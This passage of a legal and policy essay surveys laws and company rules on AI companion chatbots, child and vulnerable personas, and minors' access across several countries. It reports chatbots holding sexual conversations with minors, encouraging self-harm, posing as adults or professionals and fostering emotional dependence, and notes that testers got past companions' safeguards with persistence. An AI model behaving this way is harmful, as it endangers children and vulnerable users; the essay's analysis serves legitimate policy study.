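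A platform that learns some of its personas behave this way and leaves them up falls between these cases. Knowing about a result is different from intending it, and the section mentions neither knowledge nor recklessness. A company that kept promoting such a persona after several complaints would find it harder to deny intent, but the state would still have to prove it.

Even a company that breaks the rule can avoid penalties in several ways. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. He must give the company written notice and wait 60 days, and he can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and explains in writing how it did so. A company is not liable when "another person" uses its system in a forbidden way, which may excuse many platforms whose users write the personas. It is also not liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing. Penalties run from $10,000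 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

The section might also face a constitutional challenge. It applies to conversations that are not obscene and has no exception for literary value, so a company could cite *Ashcroft* against it. Another clause forbids courts to read the chapter as a restriction on free speech. A judge could use that clause to limit the section to obscene conversations, which would let it survive the challenge but make it much weaker.

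Since September 2025, it has also been a crime in Texas to possess or promote obscene images that appear to show a child, including cartoons and AI-generated pictures. Texas is outside the Seventh Circuit, so *Anderegg* does not bind its courts, though a defendant there could still rely on *Stanley*.

### The United Kingdom

British law treats images that look like photographs more severely than other images. An artificial image that "appears to be a photograph" counts as a pseudo-photograph, however it was made. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that making, possessing or sharing AI-generated abuse images is already a crime.

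In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, including a drawing or cartoon of an imaginary child. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either focus on the child's genitals or show a sexual act listed in the Act. A character counts as a child if the main impression the picture gives is of a child, so writing "aged 21" under an anime character who looks 12 is no defence. The maximum sentence is three years.

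Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. People who did not know what they had, and had no reason to suspect it, have a defence. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

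According to the government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. The Act contains no exemption for developers. The words "made or adapted for use" protect developers of general models, since nobody builds a general model for this purpose. A companion app would be at greater legal risk if it had tuned its image generator to draw sexualised children. A creator whose persona came with instructions for producing such pictures might be too. The offence does not cover a persona that produces only text, however abusive the text is.

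The Act also creates an offence of possessing or publishing pornography in which an adult pretends to be under 16. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication. Several conditions keep it narrow:

- The image must show, explicitly and realistically, sexual activity between two people.
- A reasonable person looking at it would think that both of them were real.
- The same person would think that at least one of them was under 16 or pretending to be.
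- The pretence must not be "fanciful", which means that viewers could believe it.

The Home Office, Ministry of Justice and Department for Transport's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), gives examples of the last condition. The offence does not cover an adult in a nappy who plays a baby, and the departments did not intend it to cover someone who is clearly an adult and merely wears a school uniform. The more convincing the performance, the more likely it is to be illegal. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Baroness Bertin, who had led a review of pornography for the government, likewise told the House of Lords that the offence was "not about criminalising benign fantasy". The minister explained that the age limit is 16 because the offence mirrors the law on real sexual activity. The limit is 18 for drawings and pseudo-photographs, so British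 law can treat a 17-year-old character as a child in a cartoon but not in a film with an adult actor.

This offence does not cover text role-play with an AI persona or an animated companion that nobody would mistake for a real person, but it may cover a convincing generated video. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the people shown were real, so it may not matter whether they exist. Viewers can also take into account any accompanying sound or information. If a platform published a realistic sexual picture of two young-looking adults with a description saying that one was 15, the description might make the picture illegal. The memorandum discusses only human performers, so courts may have to decide whether the offence also covers generated characters. Even if it does, it would not cover most companion pictures, because they show one character alone.

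Neither the image-generator offence nor the role-play offence was in force in the version of the Act current in late August 2026. Ministers still have to set a date for them to take effect.

No British offence specifically covers written sexual fiction about children, but general obscenity law can still apply. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it a crime to publish an article that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. In *R v GS* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that a man could commit this offence by sending messages about child abuse to one other person in a private chat. A chatbot user isn't talking to another person, but a company that sends the bot's replies to the user might be publishing them. The 2026 Act lets ministers grant a defence to people who test AI systems for prohibited material. That defence can cover obscene publication, so the Act's drafters seem to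 have thought that testers might otherwise be at risk of prosecution.

Possessing written advice on how to abuse children is also an offence, and the Act will extend this to advice on making abuse images. The offence would still cover such advice if a persona gave it in character, though an ordinary fictional scene contains no advice. During the bill's passage, the House of Lords also voted for offences of creating or providing a chatbot that can make illegal content (House of Commons Library, 2026). Such offences would still depend on which content other laws made illegal.

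### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Under Canada's Criminal Code, written material is illegal if it advocates sexual activity with a minor that would be a crime, or if its "dominant characteristic" is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. The Code treats audio recordings similarly, so it could also apply to a companion's voice.

In the leading case, *R v Sharpe* (2001), police had found a man with photographs of boys and stories he had written. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possessing child pornography and held that the "person" in it can be imaginary. It made an exception for anything people write or draw alone and keep strictly to themselves, because punishing this would come close to punishing thought. At trial the next year, the judge convicted Sharpe over the photographs but acquitted him over the stories, finding that they had some artistic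 merit.

In 2005, Parliament added the provision on a work's dominant characteristic because the earlier law covered only writing that advocated a crime. It also replaced the defence of artistic merit with a narrower one. To use the new defence, the accused must have a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and the material must not pose an undue risk of harm to minors.

A chatbot conversation may not fit the exception from *Sharpe*. It is doubtful that the user created it alone, because a company's model generated half of it. The company also usually keeps a copy. A Canadian could therefore break the law by developing a sexual story about a child with a companion app, even if writing the same story in a notebook would have been legal.

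Australian law is broader still. Federal and New South Wales law both ban material that shows or describes a child in a sexual context, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. The text only has to imply that the person is a child. Courts consider literary, artistic or educational merit, but it does not guarantee an acquittal. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that characters from a television cartoon could count as persons.

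A recent prosecution shows how broadly a court can read "implied to be". In March 2025, police in New South Wales charged a novelist over a book about an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a small child in a sexual relationship with an older man. According to press reports, a magistrate found the novelist guilty in February 2026. The character's stated age was not a defence, because the magistrate considered what the scenes brought to a reader's mind. An Australian court could treat a persona the same way if its description gave its age as 18 but it talked and behaved like a toddler. The British offence has no equivalent for text, and its exception for fanciful pretence might well excuse a film of the same story.

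A 2011 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise visual depictions of child sexual abuse, including realistic images of children who do not exist. They may exempt images of adult performers who look like children. The directive does not cover text, and national laws differ. Germany, for instance, punishes distributing written fiction about child sexual abuse but not possessing it.

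### Should words alone be a crime?

The free-expression objection starts from the fact that writing a sentence harms no child. That was the core of *Ashcroft*, and it applies even more strongly to words than to images. Banning words also comes closer to banning thoughts. In *Stanley*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not dictate what a man reads when he is "sitting alone in his own house". Someone typing privately to a chatbot is in much the same position as that man, or as someone writing a diary.

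A broad offence can also deter literature. Novels and survivors' memoirs describe child abuse for good reasons, but their writers cannot know in advance what a magistrate will find offensive. The justices in *Ashcroft* pointed out that Shakespeare's Juliet is 13. Teenagers who write about sex between people their own age also risk prosecution under such an offence. Canada avoids part of this problem because its rule on descriptions covers only sexual activity that would itself be a crime, and sex between two 15-year-olds usually isn't.

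The UK government replied to a similar objection when it defended the role-play offence. It argued that this kind of pornography could normalise sex with children, lead some viewers to real abuse images, and teach young viewers to see abuse as ordinary and not report it. It also wanted to reinforce the message that sex with a child is illegal. It admitted that there is "limited evidence" that such material leads directly to abuse, and relied partly on the protection of morals, where European human-rights law gives governments wide discretion. The government was defending a ban on images. Some of its arguments apply equally to text, but its argument that people in a film may never have agreed to appear does not.

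A more specific reply is that talking with a persona is closer to rehearsing abuse than to reading about it, because the persona answers, adapts to what the user wants and can seem to consent. If this makes people more likely to harm children, it is the strongest reason to treat chatbots more strictly than novels. This argument depends on causal evidence, and the American government did not have enough of it to win *Anderegg*, even for photorealistic pictures.

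For now, the case for imprisoning people over private text is weak. Two of the four arguments in *Anderegg*, about the market for real images and the difficulty of telling real from fake, barely apply to words. The other two depend on that missing evidence. A rule for companies is easier to defend. A business that sells sexual conversations with a child persona lacks the privacy interest of someone writing a diary, and the Texas approach does not target readers or writers. However, cautious companies may also block legitimate fiction about young people, particularly if they cannot tell what the law requires.

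### Fictional adults who are vulnerable

Almost none of this law applies to vulnerable adult personas. The Texas section is about imitating a child, and the definitions in Canada, Australia and the EU depend on age. A sexual text scene with a captive woman, or with a man who has a severe intellectual disability, is legal in most of these places unless it is obscene.

The UK has offences that protect real people whose mental disorder prevents them from choosing freely, and stricter rules for their carers, but it has no counterpart for fictional people in the same situation. The closest rules are about violent images. The UK bans realistic pornographic images of rape, and the 2026 Act will add images of strangulation. A photorealistic picture of a captive persona could therefore be illegal because of the act it shows, but the same scene in words would not be.

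The law may cover some of these personas by accident. A creator who knows little about intellectual disability may write an adult character who talks like a five-year-old, and a court could decide that the text implies a child. A sexual scene with that character would then be illegal for a poor reason, since adults with disabilities are not children. The law would not cover a disabled character who talked like any other adult, even in a scene where someone exploits her. A company that wants to prohibit scenes of exploitation will have to write its own rule.

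## What must chatbot providers do under child-safety law?

Newer laws for chatbot companies depend mainly on who is using the chatbot, whereas criminal law on fictional children depends mainly on what the material shows. Many of the newer laws hold the provider responsible when a 14-year-old has a sexual conversation with a persona of any age. If a 40-year-old has the same conversation with a 14-year-old persona, most of these laws require little more than a notice that the character is an AI.

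This reflects the cases that prompted the laws, such as that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI persona. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Clement-Jones raised his death in the House of Lords, and American legislators have often cited it too. Legislators wanted to protect children who use chatbots, and gave much less thought to the personas adults ask chatbots to play.

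### The American state laws

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations, but five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation. All except Hawaii exempt business tools and narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. For example, a game character who is a blacksmith's daughter and can only discuss the player's next quest would probably be exempt.

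| Duty | States | Users it protects | When an adult talks to a minor persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI | 12 | Everyone, with stricter rules for minors in several states | Applies |
| Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | 12 | Everyone | Applies to what the user expresses |
| Limit sexual content, manipulation and features that prolong use | 10, with variations | Minors | Does not apply |

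Duties that protect all users can still affect how a provider runs a child persona. Washington requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whoever the user is. A provider could break that rule if its persona of a nine-year-old insists that he is a real boy.

The suicide rules concern the user's state of mind, not the character's. Suppose a trainee counsellor practises with a persona of a suicidal 15-year-old. The provider has no duty to find help for the character, but a crude detector that scans the character's messages as well as the user's might still interrupt the exercise.

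Most of the extra duties towards minors apply only when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, which gives companies some incentive not to find out. Colorado and Georgia therefore require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age. Georgia requires the effort to be proportionate to the risk of users reaching features that generate sexually explicit content.

Connecticut has the strictest test. Other states mostly require providers to take reasonable measures against harmful replies, but Connecticut forbids them to offer a companion to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut lists more of these interactions than any other state. Nearly every general model would fail this test if courts read it literally, as with the wording that Texas legislators dropped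 from their bill. Minors would then lose access to almost all companions.

Providers will find it hard to argue that their filters made a harmful conversation unforeseeable, because testers in published studies got past AI companions' safeguards with a little persistence. Many companies will probably find it easier to exclude minors than to prove that a model cannot have such a conversation.

Colorado's law matters most for vulnerable personas. It requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent responses to minors that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". A persona who tells a 13-year-old that she stops eating whenever he logs off would seem to break this rule. The rule probably allows a persona who is ill in a story, as long as she never makes the user responsible for her.

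In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on how to judge whether a provider had done enough. He would consider which safeguards were available and how well they worked, and whether the provider had tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records. Tobey and colleagues think other states may follow the final version because they have no comparable guidance. But the rule on emotional dependence protects only minors, so it would not have covered the 76-year-old who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot.

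None of the requirements Tobey and colleagues describe depends on the persona's age. A company could meet all of them and still sell adults sexual conversations with a 12-year-old character. The state law that directly addresses this, section 552.057 in Texas, is not one of the twelve.

### California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes only narrow duties, even toward minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Even a very explicit written scene between a teenage user and a teenage persona might involve neither. Injured users can sue, so violating even these limited duties can be expensive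 for operators.

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of specified harms. Newsom objected that the bill might unintentionally stop minors from using such products at all. Connecticut adopted a test similar to AB 1064's the next year.

LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills in September 2026, which included limits on chatbot sessions. One of the new laws, SB 1119, looks much broader than SB 243. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) sorts the provisions of chatbot bills into 19 categories. Its pre-signing entry for SB 1119 and a related Assembly bill covers 15 of them, while no law already enacted covered more than nine.

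One of those categories covers restrictions on humanlike behaviour, including simulated loneliness or distress. Legislators have thus begun to regulate how needy a persona may seem, though they rarely mention its apparent age.

New York's existing law on AI companions requires regular disclosures and a protocol for suicidal users, but it imposes no extra duties towards minors. By August 2026 the state legislature had passed another chatbot bill, S 9051, and a bill on toys that contain chatbots. Talking toys often have childlike characters, but the toy bill aims to protect the children who own the toys.

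### The GUARD Act

The US Senate's proposed *GUARD Act* (2026) would bar minors from AI companions. A substitute text from Senator Josh Hawley defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show lasting affection, invite emotional disclosures, or present a persistent persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. This definition covers a chatbot that plays a flirtatious boyfriend, but it could also cover one that plays a friendly dragon, remembers a child's name and asks how school went. In September 2026, Congress was still considering several chatbot bills and had not enacted this one.

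Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect and restore each one only after checking that the user was an adult. They could use an identity document, a bank or app-store record based on one, or another commercially reasonable method, but a date of birth typed in by the user would not be enough. They would have to repeat the check periodically. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

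The bill would also make it an offence to provide a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide or violence. Reckless disregard is a lower standard than the intent required in Texas, so a company that ignored repeated complaints would face a much greater risk of liability under the bill.

Yet these offences depend on who receives the content. One clause refers to obscene pictures of children, but only as something a chatbot must not show to a minor. For an adult who asks a companion to play a child, the bill would add an age check and some notices. It would leave the conversation itself to other laws, and it expressly preserves state rules that are at least as protective as its own.

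### The United Kingdom

Whether Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on how the service works. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- Users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other.
- It does not search several websites or databases to produce its answers.
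- It does not generate pornographic content.

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, services that publish pornographic images, video or audio must use highly effective age assurance. The pornography rules do not cover sexual text.

The UK's Online Safety Act is more likely to cover a site where people publish personas for each other than an app with a single companion. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* points out that content a user generates through software can count as user-generated. The Act might therefore cover a child persona on Character.AI but not the same persona in a private app whose owner wrote every character.

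Covered services must deal with illegal content whatever the user's age. This duty applies to sexualised pictures of a minor persona even when only adults see them, including drawings that are illegal. It applies much less often to text role-play, which is usually legal in Britain.

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service capable of generating AI content, including services based abroad. Ministers can also require providers to report AI-generated child abuse material, and let Ofcom investigate and fine providers. The power is already in force, but the duties will not exist until ministers make regulations. If they have not put a draft before Parliament by 31 December 2026, they must report on their progress.

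Ministers can use this power, whatever the user's age, against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. They cannot use it to prohibit a lawful text conversation just because one of the characters is a child.

Law firms disagree about whether the Act also made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces banned content. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* say it did. Osborne Clarke describes only the power to make regulations. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still treated the offence as a proposal in June, six weeks after the bill became law.

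Osborne Clarke is right. The House of Lords approved the offence in March 2026, but the government opposed it. On 16 April Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the offence, asked the Lords to insist on it, and they refused by 121 votes to 115. The Act's provisions on AI services are section 248 and a duty in section 249 to report progress. The government's list of measures in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also includes the power over chatbots but no offence of supplying one. Wiggin and Clyde & Co seem to have described the version that the Lords approved in March.

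The minister, Lord Hanson, told Parliament that the government shared Kidron's aim but wanted an enforceable scheme within the Online Safety Act, according to Parallel Parliament. Kidron answered that the planned regulations gave parents and children no way to seek redress.

Her offence might not have helped with minor personas anyway because, according to RPC, it covered pornography only when the user was under 18. For adult users, it covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety.

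The government's other plans also depend on the user's age. CMS (2026) reports that ministers plan to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, and to make other chatbots restrict "intimate functionalities" for them. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 separately lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or features, even where the content is legal. The UK government has promised the first regulations on children's online safety by the end of the year, with changes in spring 2027 (*Fact sheet*, 2026).

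### The European Union, Australia, Brazil and China

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems for producing CSAM and for "nudification" (making fake nude pictures of real people). The ban protects the people in the pictures, regardless of who uses the system. In companion apps, it mainly affects image generators. A sexual conversation with an invented child would probably fall outside the ban unless the app also produced pictures.

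An older clause of the AI Act forbids systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age or disability in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. The clause protects vulnerable users, so it could apply to a persona that pretends to be helpless to get money from a confused pensioner, but not to a user who mistreats a helpless persona.

Australia comes closest to imposing a general duty on providers based on the persona. Under industry standards in force since December 2024, services whose generative AI could produce the most serious kinds of material must guard against it. That material includes offensive descriptions of someone who is, or appears to be, a child, so the duty can cover text and characters who only appear to be children. It applies even when every user is an adult.

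The newer Australian codes again focus on the user's age. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025) reports that eSafety announced them in September 2025 because chatbots had encouraged suicide or held sexually explicit conversations. Since March 2026, they have required companion services that allow such content to keep children away from it. The legal notices eSafety sent to four companion providers in October 2025 also concerned the protection of young users. The card-sharing site that left Australia in response did not have to change its catalogue for users elsewhere.

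Brazil's child-protection statute for online services, known as ECA Digital, took effect in March 2026. It covers services designed for children and services they are likely to use. Services with content unsuitable for minors may not rely on users to state their own age. Providers must also remove apparent child sexual abuse or exploitation content and report it to the authorities, regardless of who viewed it. The Attorney General's notice to Meta relied on older law, so a similar case would now rest on clearer duties.

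China's rules on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, forbid providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners and similar intimate relationships. A provider may not offer a 15-year-old an AI girlfriend or an only child an AI little brother, even if the chats are never sexual. The rule protects young users from dependence, and adults may still have an AI little brother. China's general ban on obscene material applies to adults as well. In 2025 a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers of a companion app over its sexual chats, so a Chinese provider has reason to block sexual role-play with a persona of any age.

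### Enforcement and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

American authorities have so far relied mostly on general consumer law. The FTC's inquiry uses a power to demand information for a study. Such an inquiry is not an accusation of lawbreaking, though it can lead to a case.

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, accusing the company of misleading families about its product's safety and exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. In an earlier private suit, brought by Setzer's mother, a federal judge in Florida allowed the case to proceed in May 2025 and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled in that case on how far free speech protects a persona's replies. Companies that challenge the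 new state laws will probably raise the same question.

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, later entered bankruptcy. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) describes a notice that 40 attorneys general from both parties filed in the bankruptcy court on 14 October. The attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets. They raised concerns about safety and about the privacy of sensitive information the company had collected through its chats.

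A sale could transfer millions of personas and years of intimate conversations to a new owner, who might keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors or drop it to win back users. Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits but lets governments continue to enforce consumer law, so the states have more influence than the families.

Their complaints are again mostly about young users. The Minnesota announcement accuses Character.AI's chatbots of posing as adults and licensed professionals, showing young users sexual and violent conduct, and encouraging children to use drugs and hide content from their parents. A buyer could fix these problems and still let adults engage in sexual role-play with personas that appear to be minors. If the court attaches conditions to a sale, a sensible one would be a review of those personas before the new owner makes them available.

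### The case against age checks and bans

Age checks meant to protect children also burden adults, who must prove their age by handing over an identity document, a face scan or a financial record, often to a company they have no reason to trust. Linking a chat to a legal name is especially dangerous with companion chatbots, because those conversations can include sexual fantasies, illnesses and marital problems. In 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at one of its contractors had exposed pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents held for age-related appeals.

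Teenagers can also get around age checks by borrowing a parent's account or using a VPN to appear to be in another country, and some adults have no suitable document to prove their age. Users excluded from one service may end up on a small one with weaker filters.

Another problem with a blanket ban is that it treats all companions alike. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children use chatbots more than adults do and that some in both groups turn to them for companionship. Many children also write fictional characters. A rule like the GUARD Act's could stop a 15-year-old from continuing a long adventure story because its hero remembers her and seems to like her.

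Supporters of age checks have good answers to some of these objections. The GUARD Act would require companies to collect no more data than they need, encrypt it when they send it, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it. British ministers say many adults could avoid a new check on social media because their account is linked to a credit card or is more than 16 years old. Age checks can also be useful even if some teenagers get past them, because they can still stop a 12-year-old who comes across a sexual companion chatbot by accident. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that ruling is weaker support for age checks for chatbot conversations that are not sexual.

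The case for checking age is therefore strongest for sexual features and for companions designed to create romantic attachment. Both could plausibly harm children, and teenagers would lose little without them, which justifies some inconvenience to adults. A ban on every persona that shows affection is much harder to defend, especially where a provider could keep the story but remove the sexual content and the persona's pleas for the user not to leave.

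Age checks can even make it easier for companies to neglect personas that appear to be minors. Once a company has confirmed that a user is an adult, it has a reason to relax its filters for that user, and sexual role-play is likely to be among the first things it allows. Unless the company separately excludes these personas from its adult mode, the age check will give the user easier access to them.

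## What do companies' own rules say, and do their models follow them?

An adult who has passed an age check can still ask a mainstream chatbot to play a child, and the company's own rules largely determine how the chatbot responds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all forbid sexual content when a chatbot plays a child. They differ on romance without sex, and most have no clear rule about ordinary child characters or vulnerable adults. Much less is known about whether their models follow these rules.

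Companies write these rules in two forms. A usage policy is part of the contract with users and with businesses that build on a model, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to follow it. A user can therefore break a usage policy by asking for something it prohibits, even if the model refuses.

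The table compares the rules of four companies. "Silent" means the company's main rules do not mention the subject. Meta's column combines guidelines leaked to the press with statements from its spokespeople.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual content with a minor persona** | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| **Romance with a minor persona** | Ban for teenage users; usage policies silent on adult users | Ban if one party is an adult; silent on two teenagers | Silent | Ban |
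| **Non-sexual minor personas** | Silent, apart from an unclear ban on "underaged" violent role-play | Silent, unless the persona helps someone groom a child | Silent | AIs may not present as under 18 |
| **Imitation of real children** | No special rule; ban on using anyone's likeness without consent if it could seem authentic | No special rule; ban on misleading impersonation | No special rule; ban on deceptive impersonation | No special rule; ban on direct impersonation, but labelled parody allowed |
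| **Vulnerable adult personas** | No rule on the character; limits on non-consensual sex scenes | No rule on the character; ban on all explicit scenes | Silent | Not in the leaked excerpt |
| **Fiction** | Ban covers sexual content about minors "whether fictional or real" | Ban covers fiction and role-play | Child-safety rule silent; Google considers artistic context | Ban covers role-play |

### Sexual content and fiction

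OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats sexual content involving minors as the only kind of content the model must never produce. Neither a business nor a user can override the rule. The model may not translate or summarise such material when a user supplies it, though it may do this with most other restricted content. It may still discuss abuse factually, for instance in sex education or when someone describes what happened to them.

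One of OpenAI's worked examples is a request for a sexual story about a pupil and a teacher. In the approved answer, the model declines and instead offers a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "sexualizing children" but do not mention fiction. They also ban "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", which could mean role-play by underage users or role-play about underage characters. The phrase appears in a list about teenagers' use of OpenAI's products. In a statement from September 2025, OpenAI put it beside "underaged access to age-restricted goods", where "underaged" clearly describes the user. If "underaged" also describes the user in the role-play ban, an adult may ask the model to play a 14-year-old drummer boy in a war story, but if it describes the character, that request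 breaks the rules.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to sexualise minors "in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", and it counts anyone under 18 as a minor whatever the local law. An earlier version did not mention fictional settings, but it forbade users to "facilitate or depict" child abuse of any form. Taken literally, that would have stopped a novelist from writing about a father who beats his son. The current version is clearer about sexualised fiction, and because it omits "depict", it leaves more room for serious fiction about abuse.

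In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not produce written sexual material about minors, even for a business that says it needs examples to train a CSAM detector. The business might be telling the truth, but Claude can't check, and anyone could make the same claim. The example also shows that the rule applies to text.

Anthropic bans explicit content about adults too, including "erotic chats", so if Claude mistakes a 16-year-old character for a 19-year-old, an explicit scene is still against the rules. A company that allows erotica for adults doesn't have this protection, because its model has to tell a young adult character from a minor every time. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 Model Spec that it was exploring how to let users generate erotica in "age-appropriate contexts".

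Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out output that would "exploit or sexualize children", and its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating content that relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation. Taken literally, "relates to" would include a charity's leaflet for parents about abuse. Google presumably does not apply the rule that way, since it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses when it judges an output, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini gets new rules of behavior*.

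Users therefore have to guess how Google would treat a sexual story about an invented child. Google's rule for advertisers is much plainer. *Update to the Inappropriate Content* (2025) prohibits content that sexualises minors, "whether real, fictional, simulated, cartoon, AI-generated, or photoshopped". Adding that list to the Gemini guidelines would remove most of the doubt.

xAI's acceptable use policy bans the sexualisation or exploitation of children. Instructions that the company has published for Grok extend the ban to fictional depictions, although they also tell the model that some words for young people do not necessarily mean a minor. Character.AI's terms prohibit pornographic content and the sexual exploitation of minors.

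### Romance, ordinary child characters and vulnerable adults

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot to play a 15-year-old on a first date, and nothing sexual happens. Meta's guidelines forbid this outright. Anthropic's policy probably does too, because it bans promoting "pedophilic relationships, including via roleplay with the model". OpenAI's usage policies do not mention romance, so whether they allow the scene would depend on whether it sexualised the character.

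OpenAI is stricter when the user is a teenager. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and clarified in August 2026 how the model should relate to them. Fox News reports that, under the December rules, models must avoid immersive romantic role-play with these users, even when it is not graphic or is presented as fiction. Because the rules are meant to protect users, they have the strange effect of giving a 16-year-old who wants to play out a school romance less freedom than an adult who wants a scene with the same 16-year-old character.

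Few of the companies' rules cover child characters outside sexual or romantic content. Anthropic forbids content "designed to impersonate a minor", but only as an example of helping someone groom a child. The rule covers an adult who asks Claude to write messages in the voice of a 13-year-old so that he can befriend real ones, but not an aunt who asks Claude to play her young nephew so that she can practise breaking bad news to him. Meta bans AIs that present as under 18, which would rule out the aunt's role-play.

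Companies' rules on imitating real people are mostly about deception, so they are poorly suited to the worst cases. Anthropic permits "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and OpenAI's rule concerns likenesses that could "confuse authenticity". A bot that imitates a dead teenager but is labelled as fictional may deceive nobody and still be unbearable for the parents. Character.AI's terms already forbade impersonating any person when bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey were discovered, so in that case the company had failed to enforce its rule.

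None of the four companies has a known rule specifically for vulnerable adult personas, but some general rules apply to them. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec excludes depictions of "illegal or non-consensual sexual activities", except in contexts such as art or news. This exclusion would normally cover a sexual scene with a captive, but it is less clear whether it would cover one with an intellectually disabled character who seems to agree because she does not understand what is happening.

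Anthropic avoids that question by banning all explicit scenes. It also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A user who torments a helpless character for hours might break that rule, but so might one who insults Claude when it has no persona. The word "needless" presumably allows some dark fiction.

Other rules are relevant to personas whose neediness affects the user. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, according to the spec's release notes. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. A character who begs the user not to log off would go against both.

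### Meta's leaked and revised guidelines

Meta's case shows that what a chatbot may say to children can depend on a document that users never see. In August 2025 Reuters obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of internal guidance on what Meta's chatbots could say. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg the following month, the US senator Edward Markey (2025) quoted a notorious line from it that allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

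The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta's legal, policy and technology teams and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The examples of acceptable replies included compliments on an eight-year-old's body. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said such content was inconsistent with the company's policies and "never should have been allowed", and admitted that enforcement had been unreliable. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them.

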